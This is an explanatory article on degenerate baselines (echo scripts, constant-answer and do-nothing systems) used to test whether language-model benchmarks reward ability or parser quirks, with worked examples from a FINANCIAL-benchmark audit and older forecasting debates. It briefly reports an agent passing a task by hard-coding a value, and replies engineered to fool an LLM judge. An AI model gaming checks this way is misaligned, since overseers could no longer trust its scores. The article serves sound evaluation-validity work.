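# Degenerate baselines as validity checks for behavioural evaluations of language models

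## How a behavioural evaluation turns answers into a score

A behavioural evaluation judges a language model by what it outputs or does, not by its internals. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, a program checks the replies, and the share that pass becomes the model's score. People read the score as a measurement of some ability, such as arithmetic or the safe handling of dangerous requests. But the score also depends on the checking program, and a fault in that program can change the score a lot while leaving it looking ordinary.

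Evaluators can look for such faults with little effort by running a degenerate baseline through the same steps as the real models. A degenerate baseline is a trivial system built without the tested ability, such as a script that repeats each question or one that always answers "A". If it scores well, its score must come from something other than that ability, and a real model's score on the test may come from the same source.

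Machine learning researchers have long compared classifiers with trivial predictors, though not all of them do. Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026) audited FLARE, a suite of financial text tasks, in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*. They searched the papers on the two benchmarks built on FLARE for the words "majority", "base rate", "naive" and "constant", and found none of them.

### One question through the pipeline

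This example uses an invented test of 100 questions, each with four options. The answer key lists A as correct for 40 questions, B for 25, C for 20 and D for 15. Every prompt lists the options in order under the letters A to D and asks for a reply in the form "Answer:" followed by a letter. Apart from these option labels, the prompts contain no standalone capital A, B, C or D, not even the article "A" at the start of a sentence. One question asks which of four metals is liquid at room temperature, and the correct answer, mercury, is option C.

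To get from this question to a published score, an evaluation puts the question in a prompt, collects the model's output, parses it, scores it and averages the scores. Often it then compares the average with a pass mark. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) similarly divide a task in their open-source library lm-eval into a data source, a prompt template, a request to the model, rules for processing the reply, and a metric.

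A model that can solve a problem can still lose credit if the prompt leaves the required answer format unclear. *FAER* (2026) reports a small test in which one model (Qwen3-1.7B) attempted 64 school mathematics problems under two prompts, with the same parser. The second prompt added a suffix based on the marker that precedes final answers in that problem set. Readable outputs rose from 56 to 63, and correct ones from 47 to 49. The prompt can also help a system that has no ability to answer the question. The metals prompt contains the letter C, so a system that copies its input returns the right letter, along with the three wrong ones.

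The output might be "Answer: C", a paragraph about melting points that never names a letter, or half a paragraph cut off by the evaluator's length limit. Cao and colleagues checked how much harm such cut-offs did in their own runs, which had a limit of 128 tokens (word fragments). Of 1,296 outputs that named no permitted answer, only 118 stopped partway through a reasoning passage, so most of these failures had some other cause.

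The parser extracts an answer from the model's text. Cao and colleagues found that it sometimes recorded an answer the model hadn't given and sometimes missed a correct one. One FLARE task asks whether a share price will rise or fall. When a model restated the question without answering it, the parser searched the text for each permitted label in a fixed order, found "rise", and recorded that as the model's prediction. In another task, made up of yes-or-no questions about headlines, a model correctly answered "Yes" but wrote it twice, on separate lines. The parser accepted only the exact string "Yes", so it recorded a "No".

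Both parsing rules are plausible, but they can give very different scores. FLARE's usual rule returns the first label on its list that occurs anywhere in the text, while lm-eval has a rule that returns whichever label comes earliest in the text. On identical outputs, the two rules gave accuracies up to 42 percentage points apart. On Financial PhraseBank, a sentiment-labelling task with 970 items, four of seven models did better than a program that always gives the most common label under one rule, and worse under the other. The seven were open-weight models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, well below the current frontier, and the problem depends on how a model writes. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, named exactly one label in every answer, so it got 76.4 per cent under either rule.

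A stricter parser returns an answer only when the text singles one out. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models' survey answers with people's. Its parser accepts "My answer is strongly agree" but rejects a bare "Agree" when the options include both "Agree a little" and "Agree strongly", and it does not use the target answer. This protects against misreadings that happen to match the target. However, each rejected output is unparseable, meaning the parser can extract no answer from it, and some of these outputs come from models that had the answer right.

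Next the scorer decides whether the extracted answer earns credit. For the metals question, it only has to compare two letters. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) separates this step from parsing. It counts a response as "extracted" if a judge model (a language model that reads the reply) returns a valid letter, and as "correct" only if that letter matches the key. Free text is harder to score because one idea can be worded in many ways, and the best tools for recognising equivalent wordings are the models under test. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem". Multiple choice avoids it by restricting what a model may answer.

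Agents carry out tasks with tools instead of answering questions, so there is often no answer letter to extract. Instead, a test script inspects the files or database the agent leaves behind. In Harbor, one framework for such tests, the script writes a reward to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure (*Task Structure*). *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), a guideline by a reviewer for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, describes how competent agents lose credit. An agent may put a dollar sign in a field where the script expects a plain number, or solve the task by a valid route that differs from the reference solution. Terminal-Bench's *harbor index* calls the rejection of a correct solution a "false fail". The opposite error is a "false pass". In one task, an agent passed by hard-coding a value because no test checked whether the underlying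 computation had run.

The average turns the item results into one number, and in doing so it hides how many answers the parser could read. Coverage is the share of outputs from which the parser extracts an answer. If unparseable outputs count as wrong, then

accuracy = coverage × accuracy among the readable outputs.

In the runs by Cao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced 80 readable outputs on a credit-rating task with 200 items, and 41 of those outputs were right. That is 20.5 per cent of all items and 51 per cent of the readable ones. Reporting only the lower figure penalises the model for its formatting, while dropping the unreadable outputs from the denominator may overrate a system that answers only occasionally. Coverage, the share of outputs that are readable, also varies far too much between models to assume that it cancels out in a comparison. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists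 how often a pattern-matching parser failed on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The failure rate was zero for several models and 98.7 per cent for one model of 1.7 billion parameters.

Finally, the evaluator may compare the average with a pass mark, the score at which a model counts as having shown the ability. The evaluator should set this mark in advance. A system without the ability will pass if the mark is too low, and even an excellent model will miss a mark that seemed modest if the scorer rejects enough good answers.

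### What sets a degenerate baseline apart

The comparison most readers know is the random guesser. On the 100-question test, a guesser that picks each of the four letters with equal probability has an expected score of 25 per cent, whatever the answer key. That figure depends only on the number of options. It can be calculated without sending a prompt or running a parser, so it gives no information about either. A degenerate baseline produces actual outputs that go through the actual program, so its score depends on how the program handles them.

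Some benchmarks run a random agent and use its result as the zero of their scale. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of sequential decision tasks, subtracts the random agent's return from that of the tested agent, then divides by the gap between the random agent and a strong reference policy. On such a scale, a fixed, mindless strategy that beat random play would get a positive score.

A weak real model is a poor substitute for a degenerate baseline, because nobody knows exactly what it can do. If a small model gets a third of the items right, it may have a third of the ability or none. Hermes-3, one of the models in the FLARE audit, gave a readable answer to all 200 items of the credit-rating task, never by echoing the question, and was right on 34.5 per cent of them. Cao and colleagues treat this as an ordinary result about what the model can do. The score of a script that always answers "good"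 cannot be read that way, because the script has no ability to measure. A human baseline serves a different purpose. It records how well people with the ability do, which helps to interpret high scores.

In practice, the most important contrast is between a degenerate baseline and an adversary. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "null model" for a program that returns the same reply to every instruction. When the reply was a plain plea such as "Pick me!", the judge model on one popular benchmark chose it over a real answer less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers then designed replies to make the judge misread its own template, refined them by repeatedly querying a judge, and reached top-ranked win rates. Both kinds of reply are constant and empty, but only the plain one is a degenerate baseline as the term is used here. The engineered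 reply was skilfully designed to fool the scorer, so its success shows what a determined cheat could achieve. A degenerate baseline is not designed to raise the score, so if it scores well, an honest model could get the same credit by accident.

Published work uses several names for these systems.

| Term | What the system does | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate baseline | Anything trivial that lacks the ability by construction | Degenerate predictor, trivial agent; null model, if the reply is constant |
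| Echo model | Returns its input, whole or in part | Copy baseline |
| Modal-letter model | Always gives the letter that is most often correct in the answer key | Majority-class baseline, for labels of any kind |
| Do-nothing agent | Ends a task without acting | Nop agent, no-op policy |

Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write Terminal-Bench tasks, requires a "NOP check" (short for "no operation") because a task's tests should fail when nobody has supplied a solution.

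### Negative and positive controls

Laboratories have a similar problem with an assay, a procedure that detects a substance in a sample. Alongside the real samples, a technician runs a negative control, which contains none of the substance, and a positive control, which is known to contain it. A signal from the negative control points to contamination or a faulty reagent. If the positive control gives no signal, the procedure would miss the substance even where it is present.

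A degenerate baseline is the negative control of an evaluation. The positive control is an oracle, a system that is given the correct answers and should therefore get full marks. *Anchor* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, ran both. Replaying the reference solutions earned full reward on all 300 tasks, and running the tests on the untouched starting state earned zero on every task. *CFAgentBench* (2026) reports the same split on forty construction-finance tasks. In *NAQD Env* (2026), which tests whether agents withdraw from a course of action when they should, a scripted agent with the answer key was exactly right in all 180 episodes, and one that always declined was exactly right in none of 30 scenarios. Developers presumably fix the faults these checks find before publishing, so these results are weak evidence of how common such faults are.

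*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for agent tests. Task validity holds when an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity holds when the evaluation reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A degenerate baseline tests the "only if" part of both conditions, and the oracle tests the "if" part. Because the baseline has no ability and has done no work, any credit it earns is a counterexample to one of the conditions.

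The oracle is the less thorough of the two tests. Bercovich warns of reference solutions that write down an answer no agent could have worked out from the instructions. Such an oracle gets full marks on an impossible task, and it also tends to phrase its answers exactly as the scorer expects. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, planted defects in the program that grades an agent benchmark and ran eight checks against each defect. When the grader accepted only one exact spelling of a required output, the reference solution still passed, and only the check that submitted an acceptable alternative spelling caught the defect. When the grader passed everything, only the check that used episodes without the required work caught it.

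The word "oracle" has more than one meaning in this literature. Chen follows software-testing usage, where the "test oracle" is the grader. In *Agentick*, an oracle is the strongest available scripted policy, which a good agent can outscore.

A laboratory assay can often make do with one or two blanks, but a behavioural evaluation needs several degenerate baselines, because a system can lack an ability in many ways and each exposes a different fault. For example, a script that repeats the question tests whether the parser mistakes the prompt for an answer, while a script that always gives the same letter tests whether some letters are correct more often than others. The figure that matters is the floor, which is the highest score any of these baselines reaches on the test. Adding a baseline can raise the floor but never lower it, so a floor based on only one or two baselines is provisional.

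## Models that repeat the question

An echo model, a script that returns all or part of its prompt, is probably the easiest degenerate baseline to build, because it can be built without a language model or the answer key. The evaluator only has to decide how much text the script returns. It can return the whole prompt, including the instructions and any worked examples, just the input text (the sentence, passage or data that the question is about), or just the list of options.

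Repeating different parts of the prompt helps locate a fault. In the invented 100-question test, option letters stand alone only in the list of options. If a parser accepts any standalone option letter, repeating the whole prompt or only the options will earn some credit, but repeating only the question text will earn none.

### How a restated question earns credit

One output in FLARE's stock-movement task began by restating the question: "To determine whether the closing price of GILD will rise or fall", followed by the date. The parser converts the output to lower case and checks whether it contains "rise", the first label on the task's list. Because it does, the parser returns "rise" without checking for "fall", and the scorer gives credit if the price rose.

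Any other restatement of the question also contains both words, so it gets the same result. Cao and colleagues looked for echoes in four of FLARE's tasks, and within each task the parser gave every echo they found the same label. Echoing the question therefore scores the same as always answering with the label listed first in the dataset's settings.

| Task | First label on the list | Echoes found | Echoes marked correct | Score for always giving the commonest answer |
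|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock movement | rise | 1,338 | 60.0% | 58.1% |
| German credit | good | 401 | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Australian credit | good | 177 | 44.1% | 56.8% |
| Financial PhraseBank | positive | 2,161 | 19.5% | 59.5% |

For stock movement and German credit (the credit-rating task with 200 items), the first label in the list is also the most common correct answer. Responses that repeat the question therefore score about as well on these tasks as a program that always gives that answer, and their scores don't look wrong. On the other two tasks, such responses score far worse. Reordering the list of labels could change all these figures without any change in what the models wrote.

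### Echoes in the FLARE audit

Cao and colleagues ran six open-weight models on five tasks: the four above and Headlines, a set of 20,547 yes-or-no questions about news headlines. They sent FLARE's prompt both unchanged and wrapped in the model's chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message to a chat model. On the four smaller tasks they tried four limits on output length, from 16 to 128 tokens, and on Headlines they used one. This gave 204 combinations, which they call cells, and 364,260 outputs. The models always produced the most probable next token, so differences between cells come from the set-up, not random sampling.

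The echo counts come from the unwrapped prompts at the 128-token limit. Cao and colleagues flagged 4,077 outputs as echoes because the parser had extracted the label from a restatement of the options, such as "rise or fall". They then deleted the restatements and checked whether any label remained. In 1,055 outputs none did, so the model had never given an answer. In the other 3,022 the model gave an answer elsewhere in the text, and in 2,168 of these FLARE graded a different label from the one the model gave.

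Echoing the question can lower a model's score as well as raise it. If FLARE had graded the models' own choices, 1,365 of those 2,168 outputs would have changed from wrong to right and 515 from right to wrong, while 288 would have stayed wrong. The parser therefore undercounted the models' correct answers by a net 850. An echo model would expose this fault too, even though its own score shows only unearned credit.

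Echoes made up 58.6 per cent of the parsed outputs on German credit and 37.2 per cent on PhraseBank. Cao and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds, because their deletion check can reveal false alarms but not missed echoes. Many flagged outputs restate the question and then answer it, so the rates do not measure how often the models failed to answer.

How often a model echoes the question can vary by task. Hermes-3 never did so on German credit but did on 511 of the 970 PhraseBank items. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's echo rate on one task and use it to correct scores on another.

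On German credit, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B restated the options in all 200 outputs, as an echo script would, and scored 66.0 per cent, the same as a program that always says "good". EuroLLM-9B-Instruct got the same score with echoes in 99.5 per cent of its outputs. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Cao and colleagues added for some of the analyses, echoed in 61.5 per cent and scored 47.5 per cent. Hermes-3 never echoed and scored 34.5 per cent. Among the last three models, the more often a model answered without an echo, the lower it scored.

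### When an output names more than one option

An output that repeats the question names every option, so its score depends on whether the parser follows the order of its own list of options, as FLARE's general rule does, or the order in which the options appear in the text, as lm-eval's rule does. The table shows all seven models' PhraseBank scores under both rules.

| Model | FLARE's rule | lm-eval's rule |
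|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| EuroLLM-9B-Instruct | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.0% | 81.1% |

A program that always gives the most common answer scores 59.5 per cent. The last four models in the table score below that under FLARE's rule but above it under lm-eval's. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has the largest gap between the two scores, at 42.16 percentage points. The smallest DeepSeek model, however, scores 25 points lower under lm-eval's rule than under FLARE's.

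It would be tedious to try every possible rule on every model. Cao and colleagues instead compute an ambiguity rate, M, which is the share of outputs that contain two or more of the permitted labels. They call a parsing rule admissible if it always returns a label that occurs in the text, and returns nothing only when no label occurs. For any two admissible rules A and B,

|accuracy of A − accuracy of B| ≤ M.

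The accuracies of the two rules can differ by at most M, the share of outputs that contain two or more labels. If an output contains no label, both rules return nothing, and if it contains one label, both return that label. The rules can therefore return different labels only for outputs with two or more. The difference in accuracy equals M if one rule is right on all of those outputs and the other is wrong on all of them.

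If the answer key is available, the range gets narrower. Suppose a model gives 100 outputs, of which 10 contain no label, 60 contain exactly one and 30 contain several. The single label is correct in 45 of the 60, and the correct label is among the candidates in 24 of the 30. M is 30 per cent, but six of the ambiguous outputs are wrong under every admissible rule. The accuracy must therefore lie between 45 per cent, if the rule never selects the correct label from several candidates, and 69 per cent, if it selects the correct label whenever it is present. Cao and colleagues call the width of this range, here 24 points, M*. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on PhraseBank, M* was 63.4 points, and the range included 59.5 per cent, the accuracy of a constant answer. So unless the evaluation states its parsing rule, nobody can tell from its score whether that model beats a constant answer.

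Cao and colleagues tested five admissible rules on 46 cells, and the bound held in all of them. In ten cells M* was zero and the five rules agreed on every item. But four of those ten cells had coverage below 5 per cent, so there were almost no answers on which the rules could differ. A low M is reassuring only if the model also gave readable answers. Scores still depended on the rule in 13 of the 18 cells that used the chat template.

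### Credit without naming an option

The bound on M does not cover rules that return a label the output never mentions, and both programs contain such rules. In lm-eval, a fallback looks for bare option letters when it finds none of the permitted words. German credit describes loan applicants with codes such as A11 and A34, and the fallback reads the "A" as an answer. None of the 200 outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B mentioned "good" or "bad", so every admissible rule gave the model zero. With the fallback, it scored 65.5 per cent. An echo model that returned only the applicant's data would expose this fault, even if the script left out the question and the options.

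FLARE has a different fallback for German credit, Australian credit and stock movement. If the parser finds no permitted label, it tries a table of synonyms. If that fails too, it returns a default label, which is "good" for the credit tasks and "fall" for stock movement. Across six models and these three tasks, 819 of 8,892 outputs got the default. For the same DeepSeek model on German credit, the synonym table supplied one label and the default supplied the other 199, raising the model's score from zero to 66.0 per cent. With this fallback, a script that returned an empty string for every item would also score 66.0 per cent. On Australian credit, where the default is the less common answer, the fallback still raised the scores of two models that named no option from zero to 43.2 per cent.

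The default label also hides missing answers. FLARE's code counts an answer as missing only if the parser returns nothing, but with a default label the parser always returns something, so the count stays at zero.

In their audit, Cao and colleagues scored all four of the smaller tasks with FLARE's general rule, which has no default, but FLARE uses that rule only for PhraseBank. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on German credit rises from 20.5 per cent to 48.5 per cent under the rule FLARE applies to that task. They also report accuracy where FLARE reports metrics from the F1 family, which combine precision and recall, so most of their scores can't be compared with published ones.

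Under the general rule, only 15 of the 192 cells on the four smaller tasks scored clearly above a program that always gives the most common answer, and all 15 were on PhraseBank. Another 153 scored clearly below the program, and 24 were too close to call. These results are weaker evidence about financial knowledge than they seem, because 103 of the 153 failures had coverage below 90 per cent.

Headlines is the only task where the audit bears directly on published results. FLARE counts anything except a bare "Yes" as a "No" on this task, so a model that only repeats the question would have an accuracy of 68.1 per cent, the share of items whose answer is "No". Seven of the 12 Headlines cells had exactly this accuracy. The same behaviour scores 0.5995 on FLARE's own metric, and nine of the 34 scores on the benchmark's public list equal 0.5995 to four decimals. Cao and colleagues ran five of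 those nine models and found that none ever produced a bare "Yes" with the unwrapped prompt. For the other four, the only evidence is the numerical match, though a model that sometimes said "Yes" would be unlikely to get exactly that score.

Only four of the 34 published scores beat a program that always gives the most common answer for each of the nine question types in the set. Three came from GPT-4, Gemini and ChatGPT. The fourth and highest came from FinMA-7B, which the benchmark's developers had tuned on related financial data. The tuning may have improved the model's knowledge of finance, or only trained it to write "Yes" in the required form.

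A better parser may not be enough to fix scores like these. When Cao and colleagues cut each Headlines output at its first line break, two of five stuck models recovered some real signal and the other three lost up to 20 points. They recommend that evaluators instead report the prompt format, length limit, coverage, ambiguity rate and the score of a constant answer.

The audit covers one version of FLARE's code, and its conclusions do not cover tasks with free-text answers. Apart from the published Headlines scores, its evidence comes from small open-weight models. According to the audit, the method applies to other benchmarks, but the findings do not.

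### How often real models echo

Outside FLARE, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how often models repeat their prompts. The study tested six small instruction-tuned models and compressed versions of three of them. It counted a full echo if the output began with the complete prompt, and a partial echo if the output began with at least 40 per cent of the prompt before diverging. One set of 384 prompts consisted of texts that a model had already echoed at least once in ten tries. For another 384, the study fed a model's replies back to it as new prompts, ten times in a row.

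Most echo rates were low. When the models always chose the most probable next token, Qwen3.5 4B echoed 0.5 per cent of prompts in the second set, Gemma 3n 9.1 per cent and the compressed SmolLM2 15.4 per cent. Echoing was usually more common at this setting than with random sampling at a temperature of 1. This matters because many test programs, including FLARE's, use the same setting to make results repeatable.

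These figures can't be compared directly with those from FLARE. Okulska and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to produce echoes, and they warn against reading the results as rates in ordinary use. But they counted only outputs that began by repeating the prompt word for word, so the FLARE output that opened with "To determine whether" would not have qualified.

They also tested what keeps an echo going by forcing replies to begin with the first five tokens of the prompt. Gemma 3n went on to echo in 39.9 per cent of cases, even though they had chosen prompts that didn't set off echoes by themselves. They then switched off some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Switching off the 16 heads with the highest copying scores cut Gemma 3n's echo rate on the two original prompt sets from 4.97 per cent to zero, while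 switching off 16 random heads only lowered it to 4.65 per cent. So once a model starts to copy, much of the rest of the echo seems to come from general copying mechanisms. Memorised training text played a smaller part, though the echoed prompts did overlap with training data more often than the others.

Compression can also make a model restate a task and do nothing else. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, ran 327 compressed versions of models that can write code. In one kind of failure, the model repeated the problem statement in fluent prose and never supplied the function body. One 3-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B that failed this way solved none of 164 programming tasks, while a 4-bit version of the same model solved 132. Patodiya first blamed faulty file conversion, but files rebuilt from the original weights matched the published ones and failed in the same way. Patodiya therefore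 later attributed the damage to compression without a calibration step.

This test ran the code, so repeating the problem statement earned no credit. Patodiya also checked whether the share of repeated prompt lines could identify broken models without running their code. It couldn't, because most healthy models repeated the prompt too. This is unsurprising, since a complete answer to a coding task often includes the function heading from the prompt. Repetition is a problem for an evaluation only when the scorer gives credit for it.

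Larger models have copied their inputs as well. *NSW-EPNews* (Bi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) asked two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast the next day's 48 half-hourly electricity prices from the current day's. It used a loose check for copying, which flagged any forecast in which more than ten values matched any price from the day before. When the prompt contained only past prices and dates, the check flagged GPT-4o in about 95 per cent of cases. When the prompt also included news and temperatures, it flagged GPT-4o in 87 per cent of cases and Gemini in 17 per cent.

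For electricity prices, repeating the previous day's prices may also be a reasonable forecast. On the most recent half of the data, GPT-4o with the fuller prompt had a mean absolute error of 53.6 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, slightly better than the 54.6 of ARIMA, a standard statistical method, but it did worse on squared error. Bi and colleagues didn't include repetition of the previous day's prices among their baselines, so it is hard to know how much of this performance required forecasting.

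### Copying in editing tasks

An echo model earns credit on a multiple-choice test because of a quirk in the parser, and on an editing test because most of a good answer is a copy of the input. If a 20-word sentence has one wrong word and the reference version corrects only that word, an echo model that returns the sentence unchanged matches 19 of the 20 words, or 95 per cent, without correcting anything. A model that fixes the error but replaces another word with a good synonym also gets 95 per cent.

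BLEU, a metric devised for machine translation, has the same weakness. It compares runs of one to four words in the output with those in the reference. The copy shares 19 of 20 single words, 17 of 19 pairs, 15 of 18 triples and 13 of 17 runs of four. The BLEU score is the geometric mean of these fractions, about 86 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

Researchers on text simplification, where a system rewrites a sentence in plainer language, met this problem long before current language models. Coster and Kauchak (2011), in *Learning to Simplify Sentences Using Wikipedia*, worked with 137,000 pairs of matching sentences from the ordinary and the Simple English Wikipedia. Their best system had a BLEU score of 60.46, about one point higher than the 59.37 obtained by leaving every sentence unchanged.

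*BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018) compares unchanged sentences with versions that people had carefully split into shorter ones. With a single reference, the unchanged sentences had a BLEU score of 59.85 and the human versions 43.90. With eight references, the scores were 94.63 and 73.03. Extra references help the unchanged sentences because a phrase from the original counts as a match if any reference writer kept it.

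Human judges saw a much smaller difference. They gave the split versions 4.43 out of 5 for grammar, against 4.80 for the originals, and 4.70 against 5.00 for keeping the meaning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human versions, because the writers of the eight references mainly replaced words and didn't split sentences. But even among systems that did no splitting, those that changed less tended to get higher BLEU scores, with a correlation of over 0.8 between BLEU and closeness to the input.

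The most direct remedy is to score only the changes. The 20-word sentence needs one correction and the copy makes none, so the copy scores zero, however many correct words it keeps. M2 and ERRANT, two metrics for grammar correction, score edits in this way. But according to the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), marking the edits takes annotators a lot of time, and the boundaries between edits are somewhat arbitrary.

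GLEU, another grammar metric, does not need the annotation. It penalises runs of words that the output shares with the source but not with the reference, since the system should have changed these. If each of them cancels one match, the copy in the 20-word example falls from 86 to about 71, which is further below the 100 that a perfect correction gets but still high. In *GLEU Without Tuning*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2016) noted that the penalty gets weaker as references are added, because more of the source's wording appears in at least one of them. They revised the metric so that evaluators would not have to retune it whenever the number of references changed.

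A variant of BLEU called iBLEU takes a different approach and subtracts a share of the output's similarity to the input. *A Constrained Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Model for Sentence Simplification* (2017) gives the formula as

iBLEU = α × BLEU(output, reference) − (1 − α) × BLEU(output, input).

In the 20-word example with α = 0.9, the copy's score drops from 86 under BLEU to 67 under iBLEU. But the perfect correction is also very similar to the input, so its score drops from 100 to 81, and the gap is 14 points under either metric. This fits with Sulem and colleagues' finding that iBLEU matched human ratings of simplicity no better than BLEU did. Both metrics tended to give higher scores to systems whose output people found less simple.

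*Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, a 2024 study comparing metrics with human judgement, excluded the uncorrected input and the most fluent rewrites because these outliers affected the correlations. That makes sense when measuring how well a metric ranks ordinary systems, but testing whether a metric rewards doing nothing requires including the uncorrected input.

A trivial system can also score well on metrics that reward change. SARI, a simplification metric, averages separate scores for the words that a system adds, keeps and deletes. A plain copy of the input adds and deletes nothing, so it earns credit only for the words it keeps. However, *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) reports high SARI scores for a script that cuts the last 20 per cent of the words from each sentence, which may well leave the sentence unfinished. An editing test therefore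 needs at least two degenerate baselines, the plain copy and the truncated copy, and its floor must be at least the higher of their scores.

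## Models that always give the commonest answer

On the invented 100-question test, the modal-letter model always replies "Answer: A" and scores 40 per cent. It is a form of majority-class baseline. The reply names one letter in the required format, so any working parser should read it, and the score depends only on the answer key. An evaluator can find this baseline without inspecting the key by running one script per letter and taking the highest score.

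### What a guesser can expect to score

Let K be the number of options and p_k the share of items whose correct answer is k. A guesser that ignores the questions chooses each answer k with a fixed probability q_k. It earns credit when it chooses k and k is correct, which happens with probability q_k × p_k. Adding this up over all the answers gives

expected accuracy = Σ q_k × p_k.

Different values of q_k define three guessers. A uniform guesser chooses every answer equally often, a proportional guesser chooses each answer as often as it appears in the answer key, and a modal guesser always chooses the most common answer.

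| Guesser | How often it chooses A, B, C, D | Expected accuracy | On the 100-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1/K | 25% |
| Proportional | 40%, 25%, 20%, 15% | Σ p_k² | 28.5% |
| Modal | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | largest p_k | 40% |

The middle figure, for a guesser that copies the key's frequencies, is 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.285. The expected accuracy of any guesser that ignores the questions is a weighted average of the shares p_k, so it can't exceed the largest share. Here, copying the key's frequencies has an expected score 11.5 points lower than always answering A, because the guesser sometimes picks letters that are less often correct.

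Suppose a real model scores 38 per cent on 100 questions. Uniform guessing would score 25 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so the model's score is three standard deviations above chance. Its developers could truthfully say that it did significantly better than chance, even though a script that always answers A would score 40 per cent. Many results in the FLARE audit had the same problem.

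A short test can have an uneven answer key even if the test writer places each correct answer at random. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, the most common letter would be correct on about 30 questions, on average. The excess over 25 per cent shrinks as the test gets longer, but on a short test 1/K, where K is the number of options, usually understates the accuracy of the best constant answer.

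### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists had this argument in 1884 about the tornado forecasts of J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps. He forecast twice a day from March to May whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into four counts.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
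| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions (28 with a tornado and 2,680 without), or 96.6 per cent. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that the method contained a "serious fallacy". Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather, would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2 per cent, and made 51 errors to Finley's 95.

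Finley did have some skill, though. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated that the same number of tornado warnings issued at random would have caught about two of the 51 tornadoes, while Finley caught 28. Stephenson also considered what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin to decide whether to keep each tornado warning. With about half the warnings discarded, the expected counts give an accuracy of 97.4 per cent, so Finley could have raised his score by discarding good forecasts at random.

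Gilbert and others responded with skill scores, which give credit only for success beyond some unskilled standard. Gilbert estimated that 100 warnings would coincide with 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 tornadoes by luck. He subtracted these lucky hits from both parts of a ratio:

Gilbert's score = (hits − lucky hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − lucky hits).

For Finley this is 26.2 / 121.2, or 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a simpler measure that November, the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the share of quiet occasions on which he gave a false alarm. That is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. A third measure, the Heidke skill score, is a forecaster's improvement over random forecasts as a share of the improvement that perfect forecasts would achieve. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives Finley's score as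 36 per cent.

A constant forecast of "no tornado" scores zero on all three skill scores. It has no hits because it never warns of a tornado, and its accuracy is exactly what chance would give a forecaster who never warns of one. Finley's forecasts, however, get very different results on the three scores. A skill score therefore means little unless its user names the formula, and an evaluator who chose the formula after seeing the results could make the same model look weak or fairly good.

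### Remedies for an uneven key

To compare the remedies, suppose two models both score 38 per cent on the 100-question test. The first, a partial solver, chooses each letter 25 times and correctly answers 14 of the 40 A questions, 10 of the 25 B questions, 8 of the 20 C questions and 6 of the 15 D questions. The second, a habitual guesser, answers A 90 per cent of the time and C the rest, without reading the questions. Its expected score is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 per cent.

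| Measure | Always A | Habitual guesser (expected) | Partial solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original key | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| Accuracy on a balanced key | 25% | 25% | about 39% |
| Accuracy averaged over rotations | 25% | 25% | about 39% |
| Balanced accuracy | 25% | 25% | about 39% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Letters chosen | all A | 90% A, 10% C | 25% each |

The second and third rows assume that the partial solver's success rate for each letter stays the same when the options move.

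An evaluator can balance the answer key by reordering the options until each letter is correct equally often. This is easy for ordinary multiple choice, except for items with options such as "both A and B". Balancing works badly when the answers are real events. To balance Finley's tornado data, an evaluator would have to discard 2,701 of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, and the result would no longer show how many false alarms a district could expect in an ordinary spring. The key must also be balanced within each subject or question type that the evaluator reports separately, or a constant answer can still score well there.

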